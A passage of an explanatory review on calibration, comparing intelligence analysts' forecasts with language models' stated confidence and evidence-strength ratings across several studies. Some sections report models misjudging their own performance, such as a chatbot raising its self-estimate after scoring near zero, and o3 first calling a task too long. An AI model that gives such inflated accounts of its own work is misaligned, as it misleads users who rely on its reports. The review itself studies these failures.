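Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. When the researchers changed every 7.5 out of 10 to a 9 and every 9 to a 10, with matching changes at the low end, the typical gap between forecast and frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 points. They based this correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. The analysts were most cautious about hard and important questions, perhaps because they had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers.

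The scoring left out the roughly 16% of unconditional forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number, and about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. Mandel and Barnes checked how much this mattered using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074. Adding the unclear outcomes with partial marks raised this to 0.090, and treating the vague forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097, which is still good.

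In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers scored 2,013 forecasts that used verbal probabilities. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. They found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

Officials who answer on their own can be much less accurate. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. According to ScienceBlog, when they gave a statement a 0 or 100% chance of being true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two minutes of training, in which they saw how overconfident earlier groups had been, made their answers significantly more accurate.

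Managers, and often other experts, had reviewed the Canadian forecasts, whereas Friedman's officials were answering a survey. That may explain much of the contrast, but no experiment has tested this by giving both groups the same questions.

American intelligence reports are harder to score because they seldom give numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and had experienced analysts estimate the probability each one implied. They concluded that a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff in effect bet on events, was more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed this conclusion because the analysts had given their own forecasts on the same questions before interpreting the reports, so their own views could have influenced their interpretations.

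### Grading the reasoning in intelligence reports

The American agencies also grade the quality of their reports. Reviewers rate each report from poor to excellent on each standard in Directive 203. The standards include how well a report describes its sources, explains uncertainty, separates evidence from assumptions, considers alternatives and argues its case. These grades are closer to evidence-strength ratings than probabilities are, because they concern the support for a judgment.

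Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested whether different people apply these standards the same way. In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students graded 27 reports on invented reasoning problems, with about three students grading each report. The students had half an hour to study the rating scale but no training. The intraclass correlation between graders was only 0.29 when all the standards counted equally, and about zero when the researchers gave more weight to evidence and reasoning.

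In the second experiment, 36 new students first spent 45 minutes grading a practice report in small groups that had to reach a consensus. Agreement rose to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with unequal weights. The correlation between their grades and those of experienced evaluators also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61.

These figures are rough. The agreement of 0.61 comes from ten reports, and its plausible range runs from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had also picked the reports that caused the most disagreement the first time, and some of that disagreement would probably have disappeared without training. The students still disagreed a lot about how well a report described its sources and how logical its argument was. The researchers concluded that no one should grade a report alone, because a single rater's reliability stayed low even after training.

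Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, tested whether better grades go with more accurate judgments, which Marcoci and colleagues had not done. They graded 105 reports on seven of the American standards, scoring each report out of 21 points. Trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces had written the reports from public sources. Manger and van der Weide then searched news archives to see whether the predicted events had happened.

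Reports with higher grades had lower Brier scores, but the correlation was modest (−0.36). The relationship was clearer among the 80 forecasts that leaned one way or the other, where the successful ones came from reports with distinctly higher grades. Even so, about a quarter of the successful forecasts came from poorly graded reports.

Forecasts of about 50% also came from weaker reports. The predicted events happened 28% of the time, so many of these trainees probably used "even chance" to mean that they didn't know. A rating of "medium" could also mean that the rater doesn't know.

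The grade for describing sources had no significant relationship with accuracy, but the grades varied so little that even a real relationship would have been hard to detect. The average was 0.65 out of 3, no report scored above 2, and many reports misrepresented their sources or cited material that the graders couldn't trace. The grade also measured only how well the trainees described their sources. Manger and van der Weide say that the effect of the sources' actual reliability remains unknown.

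### The missing test of confidence levels

None of these intelligence studies checked the labels "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence against outcomes. The Canadian study's public data, also titled *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), include the analyst's experience, the difficulty and importance of the question, the probability and the outcome, but no confidence level. No public study appears to compare the confidence levels in intelligence reports with what later happened.

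One reason is that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021) in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many people in the American agencies resist tracking accuracy and prefer to have reviewers critique the analysis.

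A good result is also harder to define. Suppose an agency gives 200 events a 70% chance each, half with high confidence and half with low confidence. If 70 events in each group happen, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the confidence level doesn't help predict the outcomes. If 85 of the high-confidence events and 55 of the low-confidence events happen, the confidence level does help, but only because the analysts left something out of their probabilities.

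Even in the first case, confidence could be a useful guide to what Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness to new information. A fairer test would measure whether low-confidence probabilities change more than high-confidence ones as new information arrives. Analysts would have to record a probability and a confidence level for each judgment, then revisit it after a few months. This would be much like the stability test for GRADE, and it would also have to account for how much new information each judgment had received.

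## Question-answering tests: does stated confidence match correctness?

Language models are much easier to test than intelligence agencies because researchers can ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers. They ask how confident the model is in each answer, then check whether the answer is correct. They usually ask for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly confident" rather than a high, medium or low rating of the evidence. The model usually answers from memory, so it has no documents to rate. These tests can therefore show whether a model's confidence matches correctness, but not whether it reflects the quality of sources.

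In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence in words and numbers, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy well. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues tested models without such training and found that they were often overconfident, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeat the suggestion that models may be overconfident because they imitate the way people talk about certainty.

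### Average confidence hardly follows accuracy

Some of the largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question in subjects from law to physics. The models got 16 to 29% of the questions right, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

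Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, gave the same exam to 80 models, from tiny open ones to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three of the small models were in both studies and did much better in the larger one, probably because its prompt called for a short analysis before the answer, whereas Karmakar and Chatterjee mostly had them answer at once.

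The two sets of results together give the models' average confidence. When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, analysis first | ECE | Implied confidence | Accuracy, mostly at once | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 53 points | 96% | 16% | 78 points | 94% |
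| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 39 points | 90% | 26% | 67 points | 93% |
| Phi-4 mini | 46% | 46 points | 92% | 29% | 61 points | 90% |

Accuracy was 17 to 27 points lower when the models mostly had to answer immediately, but they stated almost the same confidence. Marking may explain some of the difference in accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their marking rule had marked many correct answers wrong on another exam when models reasoned first, and Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses for not following the required format.

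Average stated confidence also did not show which of two models was more accurate. By the same calculation, it was about 91% for Qwen3 0.6B, which got a quarter of the questions right, and about 90% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which got 85% right.

ECE on such a test therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that always gives its confidence as 90% will look well calibrated on an easy exam and badly calibrated on a hard one. On four easier benchmarks, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the models' internal probabilities for their answers.

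People are overconfident too, but they seem to adjust their estimates after doing a task. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a Carnegie Mellon study that asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as trivia questions, and to estimate their scores afterwards. People who predicted 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically estimate 16 afterwards, according to the lead author, Trent Cash. The chatbots' estimates tended to go up, if anything. When guessing what 20 drawings showed, Gemini predicted about 10 correct answers, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got 14 right. The researchers collected the data over two years, from versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that are now old.

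### Badly calibrated ratings can still rank answers

A model that is overconfident everywhere may still be more confident where it is more likely to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one, then spent up to three weeks on the attempts, with web search and other tools. Some turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

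| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, and it solved nine. Solving nine is a remarkable mathematical result, but the model was very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 51 points. Saying 50% every time would have given a better Brier score (0.25 against 0.35). The model still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to those it didn't (AUROC 0.71).

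Converting the percentages to three labels preserves most of this ranking. If 80% and above counts as "high", 60 to 79% as "medium" and the rest as "low", the model solved 33% of the high problems, 11% of the medium ones and 5% of the low ones. The AUROC is still about 0.70. A mathematician with time for only ten problems would do well to start with the high ones, but shouldn't expect to solve most of them.

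There were only nine successes, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9. Some of the problems were solved by the same argument, which makes the figure even less certain. The test also used forecasts rather than ratings of finished answers.

A model can also be well calibrated overall but rank its answers poorly. In the 80-model comparison, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had an ECE of only 7.5 points, because it stated about 99% confidence on average and got 92% of the questions right, but its AUROC was 0.58. GPT-4.1 mini had a worse ECE, 16.8 points, but an AUROC of 0.77, so its percentages were a better guide to which answers needed checking. Ranking also depended on the subject. When Tao and colleagues scored the models' wording, AUROC was over 10% higher in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in subjects such as law and history.

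Some newer models do well on both counts, at least on quiz questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Fifty were spatial puzzles, 50 were calculations and 50 asked for an exact word from a well-known book. The other 50 asked for facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, that could not be known without inside information. A human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

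The Brier score mixes calibration and ranking. A model that answers a share *p* of questions correctly and always states *p* as its confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores *p* × (1 − *p*). If a model with the same accuracy scores lower, its ratings carry information about which answers are correct.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
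| Human volunteer | 71% | 5 points | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 7 points | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 9 points | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 7 points | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 20 points | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34 points | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and the volunteer all comfortably beat the constant rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, even though it was one of the newest models tested.

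Some of the success probably came from recognising the type of question. The colour of the kiosk, for example, is obviously a guess. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial puzzles right, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the words and 28% of the unknowable questions. Using those percentages as the stated confidence for every question of each type would have scored 0.157, so knowing the type accounts for about half of the volunteer's improvement from 0.208 to 0.105. The models may have benefited in the same way. In ordinary use, where the questions are more alike, recognising the type would help less.

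Other methods may provide the same information as stated confidence, or better. When Tao and colleagues asked Qwen3 32B each question ten more times and counted how often the answer stayed the same, the AUROC was 0.82, against 0.69 for the percentage the model stated. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used one measure of whether a list of candidate answers was likely to include the right one and another of how closely the model's written reasoning approached an answer. Adding stated confidence to these two measures helped in only 6 of 18 combinations of exams and models.

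### When nearly every answer gets the top label

A rating can only separate answers that get different labels. If there are two labels, "high" and something lower, the AUROC works out as:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers rated lower − share of right answers rated lower)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and rates 95 of them "high" and five "medium". All five medium answers are wrong, but they are only a quarter of the 20 wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.625. If the model had rated everything "high", the AUROC would be 0.5, and readers couldn't use the label to decide which answers to doubt. The constant 50% rating in Xia and colleagues' simulation had the same problem.

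GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models as agents rather than from memory. In one condition, 118 answers came with a stated confidence of 90 or more out of 100, with an average of 98, and 81% of them were right. The other five answers had lower confidence and four were wrong, so 22 of the model's 26 mistakes came with a confidence of 90 or more. Treating 90 and above as "high" gives an AUROC of about 0.57. Anthropic's Fable 5, another frontier model from 2026, spread its ratings more widely and was better calibrated.

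Scores within the top band may still carry some information, if a model gives 99 to its best answers and 91 to its worst. A label of "high" would hide that difference.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, studied this bunching in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, they asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and compared it with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option. The correlation across individual answers averaged only 0.135. It tended to be higher where the stated scores were more spread out, since a model that gives 9 or 10 every time can't show differences in its internal confidence. But a wider spread also went with larger gaps between the stated score and the probability, so spreading the scores out would not by itself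 make them accurate.

The prompt can make the bunching worse. When the examples in the prompt all had the same confidence score, the models' own scores bunched together too. A prompt whose sample claims all end in "Evidence: high" could well have the same effect. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the internal probability.

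### Do confidence phrases keep their meaning?

A confidence phrase can be useful even if a model uses it differently than a person would. If a model is right 70% of the time when it writes "fairly certain", a reader who knows this can rely on the phrase, provided the rate stays near 70% on other questions.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether models' confidence phrases match how often they are right. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models on seven sets of questions, including mathematics, medicine and law. For each model, they measured how often answers with a given phrase were right in one part of a set, then took that rate as the confidence the phrase expressed in the rest. The average calibration error was 8.2 points, but it rose to 17.7 when they applied the rates from one set to another. Asking the models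 for a percentage instead gave an error of 16.6 points, so measuring what each phrase meant gave better results than percentages only for questions of the same kind.

A phrase's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set of questions, so "fairly certain" went with more accurate answers in an easy subject than in a hard one. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between question sets. The average correlation between sets was only 0.21, and 0.37 for the most consistent model, so one phrase could go with more accurate answers than another in medicine but less accurate ones in law. More accurate models tended to be more consistent.

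Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar test on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. They asked each question several more times and measured how often the new answers contradicted the original, rather than checking whether answers were correct. For each uncertainty phrase, they took the average agreement across the answers that used it as the model's internal confidence.

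The order of the phrases looked much steadier by this measure. The correlation between sets of questions was 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models, including 0.83 for GPT-5, but only 0.32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the phrases' levels were close together, with a typical spread of only 8 to 29% of their average, even though the agreement behind individual answers usually ranged from none to complete.

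Much of the correlation came from whether a model hedged at all. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. It held up for a few models, such as Qwen3 1.7B, at about 0.78. Many of the others were reliably less confident internally when they hedged, but their choice of hedge revealed less about how confident they were. Similarly, only "high" stood out among the grades in the Cochrane updates.

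This test can't show whether the phrases track truth. A model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it every time, and it would then count as fully confident.

### Words against numbers

Tao and colleagues compared three measures of confidence from the same responses: the percentage the model stated, the hedging in its explanation, and the average probability it assigned to the words it wrote. A separate model read the explanation and scored the hedging from 0 to 1. Averaged over the 80 models, the hedging score performed best, by about 10% on both ECE and AUROC.

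Much of the advantage for words seems to come from weak models. Qwen3 0.6B had an AUROC of 0.76 for its hedging and 0.53 for its percentages. The researchers found that small models often ignored the instructions, and the judging model tended to score such responses as unsure. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the hedging score partly reflected failures to follow instructions. The difference was small among stronger models. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.75 for both, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.75 for words and 0.76 for percentages, and DeepSeek's reasoning model had 0.74 for words and 0.78 for percentages.

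For GPT-4.1, whether word probabilities or stated percentages did better depends on the measure. The word probabilities were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 7.4 points against 17.6, but worse at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.75.

Which format works better also depends on the model and on what the prompt asks for. In Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, models answered SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. The researchers tried an ordinary prompt, one that told the model to hedge when uncertain, and one that asked for a percentage. A small model trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences turned the wording into numbers. The AUROCs were:

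| Model | Words, ordinary prompt | Words, told to hedge | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Telling the model to hedge helped in every case. Without that instruction, the wording of GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick was no better than chance at indicating whether an answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 4's wording was a good guide to correctness but its percentages were useless, while the reverse was true of GPT-5. The scoring counted "I don't know" as zero confidence, so a model could do well partly by declining questions it would have got wrong. Declining those questions is useful, but it is a different skill from rating the answers the model does give.

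Labels on a fixed scale resemble evidence ratings more than free hedging does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their seven labels with percentages in the same six open models. They presented each of the four options on a multiple-choice question as the model's own answer and asked how confident it was. The average ECE was 50 points for labels and 61 for percentages, and labels did better in five of the six models. Both errors are very large because the models gave high confidence to many wrong options. Some of the labels' advantage may come from converting them to percentages, since "high" counts as 83%, so a wrong answer rated "high" adds less error than one rated 95%.

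Zhang and colleagues ran a small test with three labels similar to high, medium and low. GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and its most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. The researchers then had the model label each answer "Very confident", "Moderately confident" or "Uncertain", and counted these as three votes, two votes and one. Accuracy rose to 75.3%. When they used scores from 0 to 10 as the weights instead, accuracy was 78.3%. The three labels therefore seem to have carried some information, and the finer scale more. But the test used one small model from 2025, and asking for a different kind of rating may have changed the answers themselves.

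## Comparisons with expert grades: can models rate the strength of evidence?

To test whether a rating reflects the quality of the evidence, researchers need claims that already have a grade, ideally from specialists who read the studies. A few collections of such claims exist, mostly in medicine and climate science.

### One claim, four possible grades

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open-weight models to rate the evidence behind 3,093 medical claims. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. Six were adapted to medicine and four were trained for long reasoning, but none was a frontier system. The prompt required one of four answers: high, moderate, low or very low. Each model rated the claims once without examples and once with eight examples, two for each grade.

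Without examples, six models gave no usable ratings, because they put nearly every claim in the same grade or ignored the format. The other 16 chose the right grade for a median of 22.2% of claims, while random guessing would give 25%. The eight examples barely changed the median (21.8%).

The ratings weren't in the right order either. Rank correlation measures whether higher stated grades go with higher true grades, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The median was −0.034 without examples and 0.075 with them, so the stated grades were about as informative as the same grades shuffled at random.

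Tayebi Arasteh then tested whether the grades could be predicted from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. The test used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations for 14,425 other graded claims, to grade the same 3,093 claims. The probe was right 47.1% of the time, with a rank correlation of about 0.34. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the activations contain information about the strength of evidence that is missing from the grades the models give when asked.

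That signal seems to come mostly from vocabulary. Tayebi Arasteh trained another classifier on counts of the words and letter sequences in each claim, without using a language model. Its AUROC, which here averages how well a classifier separates each of the four grades from the rest, was 0.789, against a median of 0.718 for the probes. Adding the activations to these counts made the classifier worse. The smallest model also had the best probe, which is odd if the probe was detecting an understanding of medical evidence.

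The probe also failed to transfer between grading systems. The grades came from a US panel on preventive medical care, a US panel on community health programmes, and a database of trials. A probe trained on two of these systems and tested on the third had an AUROC of 0.520, no better than one trained on shuffled grades. On medical topics left out of training, the median AUROC was 0.58, but topics ranged from 0.39 to a perfect 1.00. The highest scores came from topics whose claims all had the same source, so the probe could score well just by recognising the source.

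### Could anyone have graded these claims?

Accuracy is a weak measure here because the grades are unevenly distributed. Of the 3,093 claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so always answering "low" would score 48.5%. That is higher than the best model's stated grades (38.8%) and the typical probe, even though it gives no information about any claim. Tayebi Arasteh would have excluded a model that always answered "low".

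The stated grades were therefore inaccurate partly because the models tended to give certain labels. Without examples, the models typically did better than the probe on claims graded moderate, but about 40 points worse on claims graded low or very low. They probably overused "moderate", as intelligence analysts may do.

Rank correlation doesn't improve just because a model's favourite label happens to be common, so it is stronger evidence that the stated grades were uninformative. But it still depends on the grades used for comparison, and hardly any of them came from experts. Trialstreamer, a database that software compiles from reports of randomised trials, supplied 96% of the graded claims in the collection. The software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh sorted the trials by this estimate and called the top quarter moderate, the middle half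 low and the bottom quarter very low. Most trials had good scores, so two trials with similar scores could get different grades. Risk of bias is also only one of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down.

The models saw only the claim, not the study behind it. One claim in the very low group was "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". Even a professor of dentistry couldn't tell from this sentence how many samples there were or how the researchers had assigned them. The test of the models included no human graders for comparison. Giving a few hundred of the same sentences to GRADE reviewers would show how much of the failure was due to the task.

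The word counts predicted the grades to some extent, so the sentences must contain some clues. Perhaps trials are better in some fields than in others, and the vocabulary shows which field a claim comes from. But the word-count classifier and the probe had over 14,000 graded claims to learn such patterns from, while the models had eight at most. Part of the gap between the probe and the stated grades therefore comes from the probe's training on this study's marking scheme. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or some training might narrow the gap.

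The same grade also meant different things in each system, which makes the failure to transfer less surprising. "Low" meant a middling bias score in the trial database but insufficient evidence in the community health findings. A probe that had learned one meaning perfectly could still fail on the other.

Of the 513 claims graded high in the collection, 395 are overturned medical practices, which got "high" by default unless their source listed another grade. These practices could have shown whether models rate the strength of the evidence or the truth of the claim, but the text can include the trial that overturned the practice. One item describes the use of locked boxes to prevent pesticide poisoning in rural Asia, then reports that they made no difference in a trial of more than 53,000 households in Sri Lanka. The study counts this item as strong evidence for a false claim. A careful reader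 could answer "high" because the trial was large, or "low" because the boxes didn't work.

Tayebi Arasteh also reports that the models represent evidence strength and truth separately. In a subset of claims where the two were statistically unrelated, the activation pattern for grade predicted truth no better than chance. But nearly all the low-grade claims in this subset came from one collection of trial findings, and the high-grade claims came from other sources. The "grade" pattern may therefore have reflected the source or the writing style.

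The study is still useful because people commonly paste a single medical finding into one of these models and ask for a grade. The model will give one, but they will probably learn almost nothing from it about the quality of the trial behind the finding.

### Climate statements with the labels removed

Climate reports offer better labels because scientists who had assessed the research chose them. In *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from the latest IPCC reports, each ending with a confidence level in brackets. They removed the level and asked models to predict it. Their test set had 50 low-confidence statements, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high, so always answering "high" would score 33.3%.

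Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test with newer models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "high" | 33.3% |
| Three college-educated volunteers, not climate experts | 36.2% |
| Keyword script written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Small classifier trained on the other statements | 53.7% |
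| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

With 300 statements, each figure could be off by about six points in either direction. GPT-4 had already scored 47.0% in 2023 when given four examples, so there is little sign of progress between the two studies. The trained classifier's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could also be due to chance.

Unlike the medical grades, these ratings were in the right order on average. On a scale where low is 0 and very high is 3, GPT-4's average rating in 2023 was 1.06 for statements experts graded low, 1.41 for medium, 1.88 for high and 1.98 for very high. But GPT-4 answered "medium" or "high" for about 270 of the 300 statements. It identified only five of the 50 low ones, which a reader would most want flagged.

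The 2025 study reports a kappa of 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure assumes a chance agreement of 25%, as if the model and the scientists used all four labels equally often. The 2023 results for GPT-4 are detailed enough to calculate chance agreement from the labels it actually used. The result is 32%, which lowers its kappa to 0.22, from 0.29 under the 25% assumption.

GPT-4 was better at telling true statements from false ones. As a check, Lacombe and colleagues had it rate 100 true and 100 false factual statements on the same scale. The true statements averaged 1.9 and the false ones 0.3, a much wider gap than between the panel's most and least certain findings. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different subjects, and factual statements are probably easier. Still, the gap suggests that a "high" rating from this model was a better sign that a statement was true than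 that the evidence for it was strong.

Some of the success on climate statements probably came from their wording. When given all 300 statements at once, o3 first replied that the task was too long and eventually wrote a short program to do it. The program looked for certain words, answering "high" for sentences with "very likely", "medium" for "suggest" and "low" for "unlikely". It beat the volunteers. "Very likely" is a good clue because the panel mostly reserves its likelihood terms for high-confidence findings.

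GPT-3.5 may also have memorized some of the scientists' labels. Its training data ended in September 2021, after the first of the three reports came out and before the other two. Without examples, its ratings rose by 0.37 of a step for each step in the scientists' labels on the first report, and by 0.18 on the later two. Perfect ratings would rise by one full step. Lacombe and colleagues take the difference between the reports as a strong hint of memorization. They also point out that the first report covers a different topic, physical climate science, and GPT-3.5 may have been better at rating claims on that topic.

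Longer reasoning did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% with no reasoning and at best 45.0% with a reasoning allowance of up to 192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its score fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. This fall and recovery doesn't support Lacombe and colleagues' claim that reasoning consistently harms calibration, and the small differences could also be noise. They did find that the model became more overconfident as the allowance first grew.

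The same study also used expert labels from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which sorts substances and exposures into groups such as "carcinogenic", "probably carcinogenic" and "possibly carcinogenic" by the strength of the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash put 66.9% of 1,053 entries in the right group without reasoning, and about 62% with it. Its accuracy was higher than on the climate statements, but the study doesn't report what always choosing the most common group would score. The agency has also been publishing its classifications since 1971, so a model could have learned many of them directly.

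### Did web search just find the label?

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that poor access to evidence limits models more than poor reasoning does. If they are right, this would be the best result for evidence ratings in any of these studies.

A simpler explanation is that the models found the answers. The test statements are lightly edited sentences from public reports, where each sentence ends with its confidence level. A search for a statement could easily return the original sentence with its label. The 2023 prompt even identified the reports as the source of the statements. The labelled dataset is also online. The 2025 study does not report blocking any of these pages or checking which ones the search returned.

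The score also looks too high to come from independent judgment. The panel's levels don't follow from a formula, so a model that weighed the evidence itself would be unlikely to match them nine times out of ten.

To find out, researchers could repeat the test with search limited to pages published before each report, so that the model could read the underlying research but not the panel's verdict. Until someone does this, the 89.3% is best treated as evidence that models can look up an expert grade. That is useful to a reader when a panel has already graded the claim, but it is little evidence of how well models rate claims that no panel has graded.

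### Models that read the trial reports

Other researchers have given models the reports of individual trials and asked them to rate the risk of bias. This is a fairer test, because the model has a description of how the trial was run. But risk of bias is only part of an evidence rating, since a GRADE reviewer also has to consider the other trials.

Cochrane has two tools for these judgments. With the older one, from 2011, reviewers rate a trial as low, unclear or high risk of bias in seven areas, such as how the researchers randomised patients. The newer one, from 2019, has detailed questions in five areas and an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

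In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested four models from spring 2025 on 100 trials with each tool. They gave the models the full article and, where available, the trial's protocol, the plan researchers write in advance. They compared the models' ratings with those in published reviews, then had each model rate the trials again.

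| Model | Kappa with humans, older tool | Kappa with humans, newer tool | Kappa with itself, newer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

On the newer tool, no model clearly agreed with the human reviewers more than chance would predict. But trained reviewers' agreement scores with each other on this tool are typically only 0.15 to 0.20, so even an excellent model couldn't score very high against them. The models were more consistent with themselves than with the reviewers, so random variation in their answers explains only part of the disagreement.

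Most of the models were also stricter than the reviewers and found at least some concerns in the majority of trials, possibly because they couldn't find trial protocols online, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. To test this, Nyrhi and colleagues used the human rating for the affected area wherever the protocol was missing. Overall agreement hardly changed for ChatGPT o3, so its strictness had other causes.

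A rater who is too strict can still put trials in a useful order. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) provide enough data to check this in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*. They had GPT-4o rate 75 trials with the older tool, using only the methods sections. Its overall rating matched the Cochrane reviewers' in 50.7% of trials (kappa 0.22). The reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials as high risk, so always answering "high" would have matched them in 70.7% of trials.

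| GPT-4o's rating | Trials | Rated high risk by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| Unclear | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| High risk | 30 | 28 (93%) |

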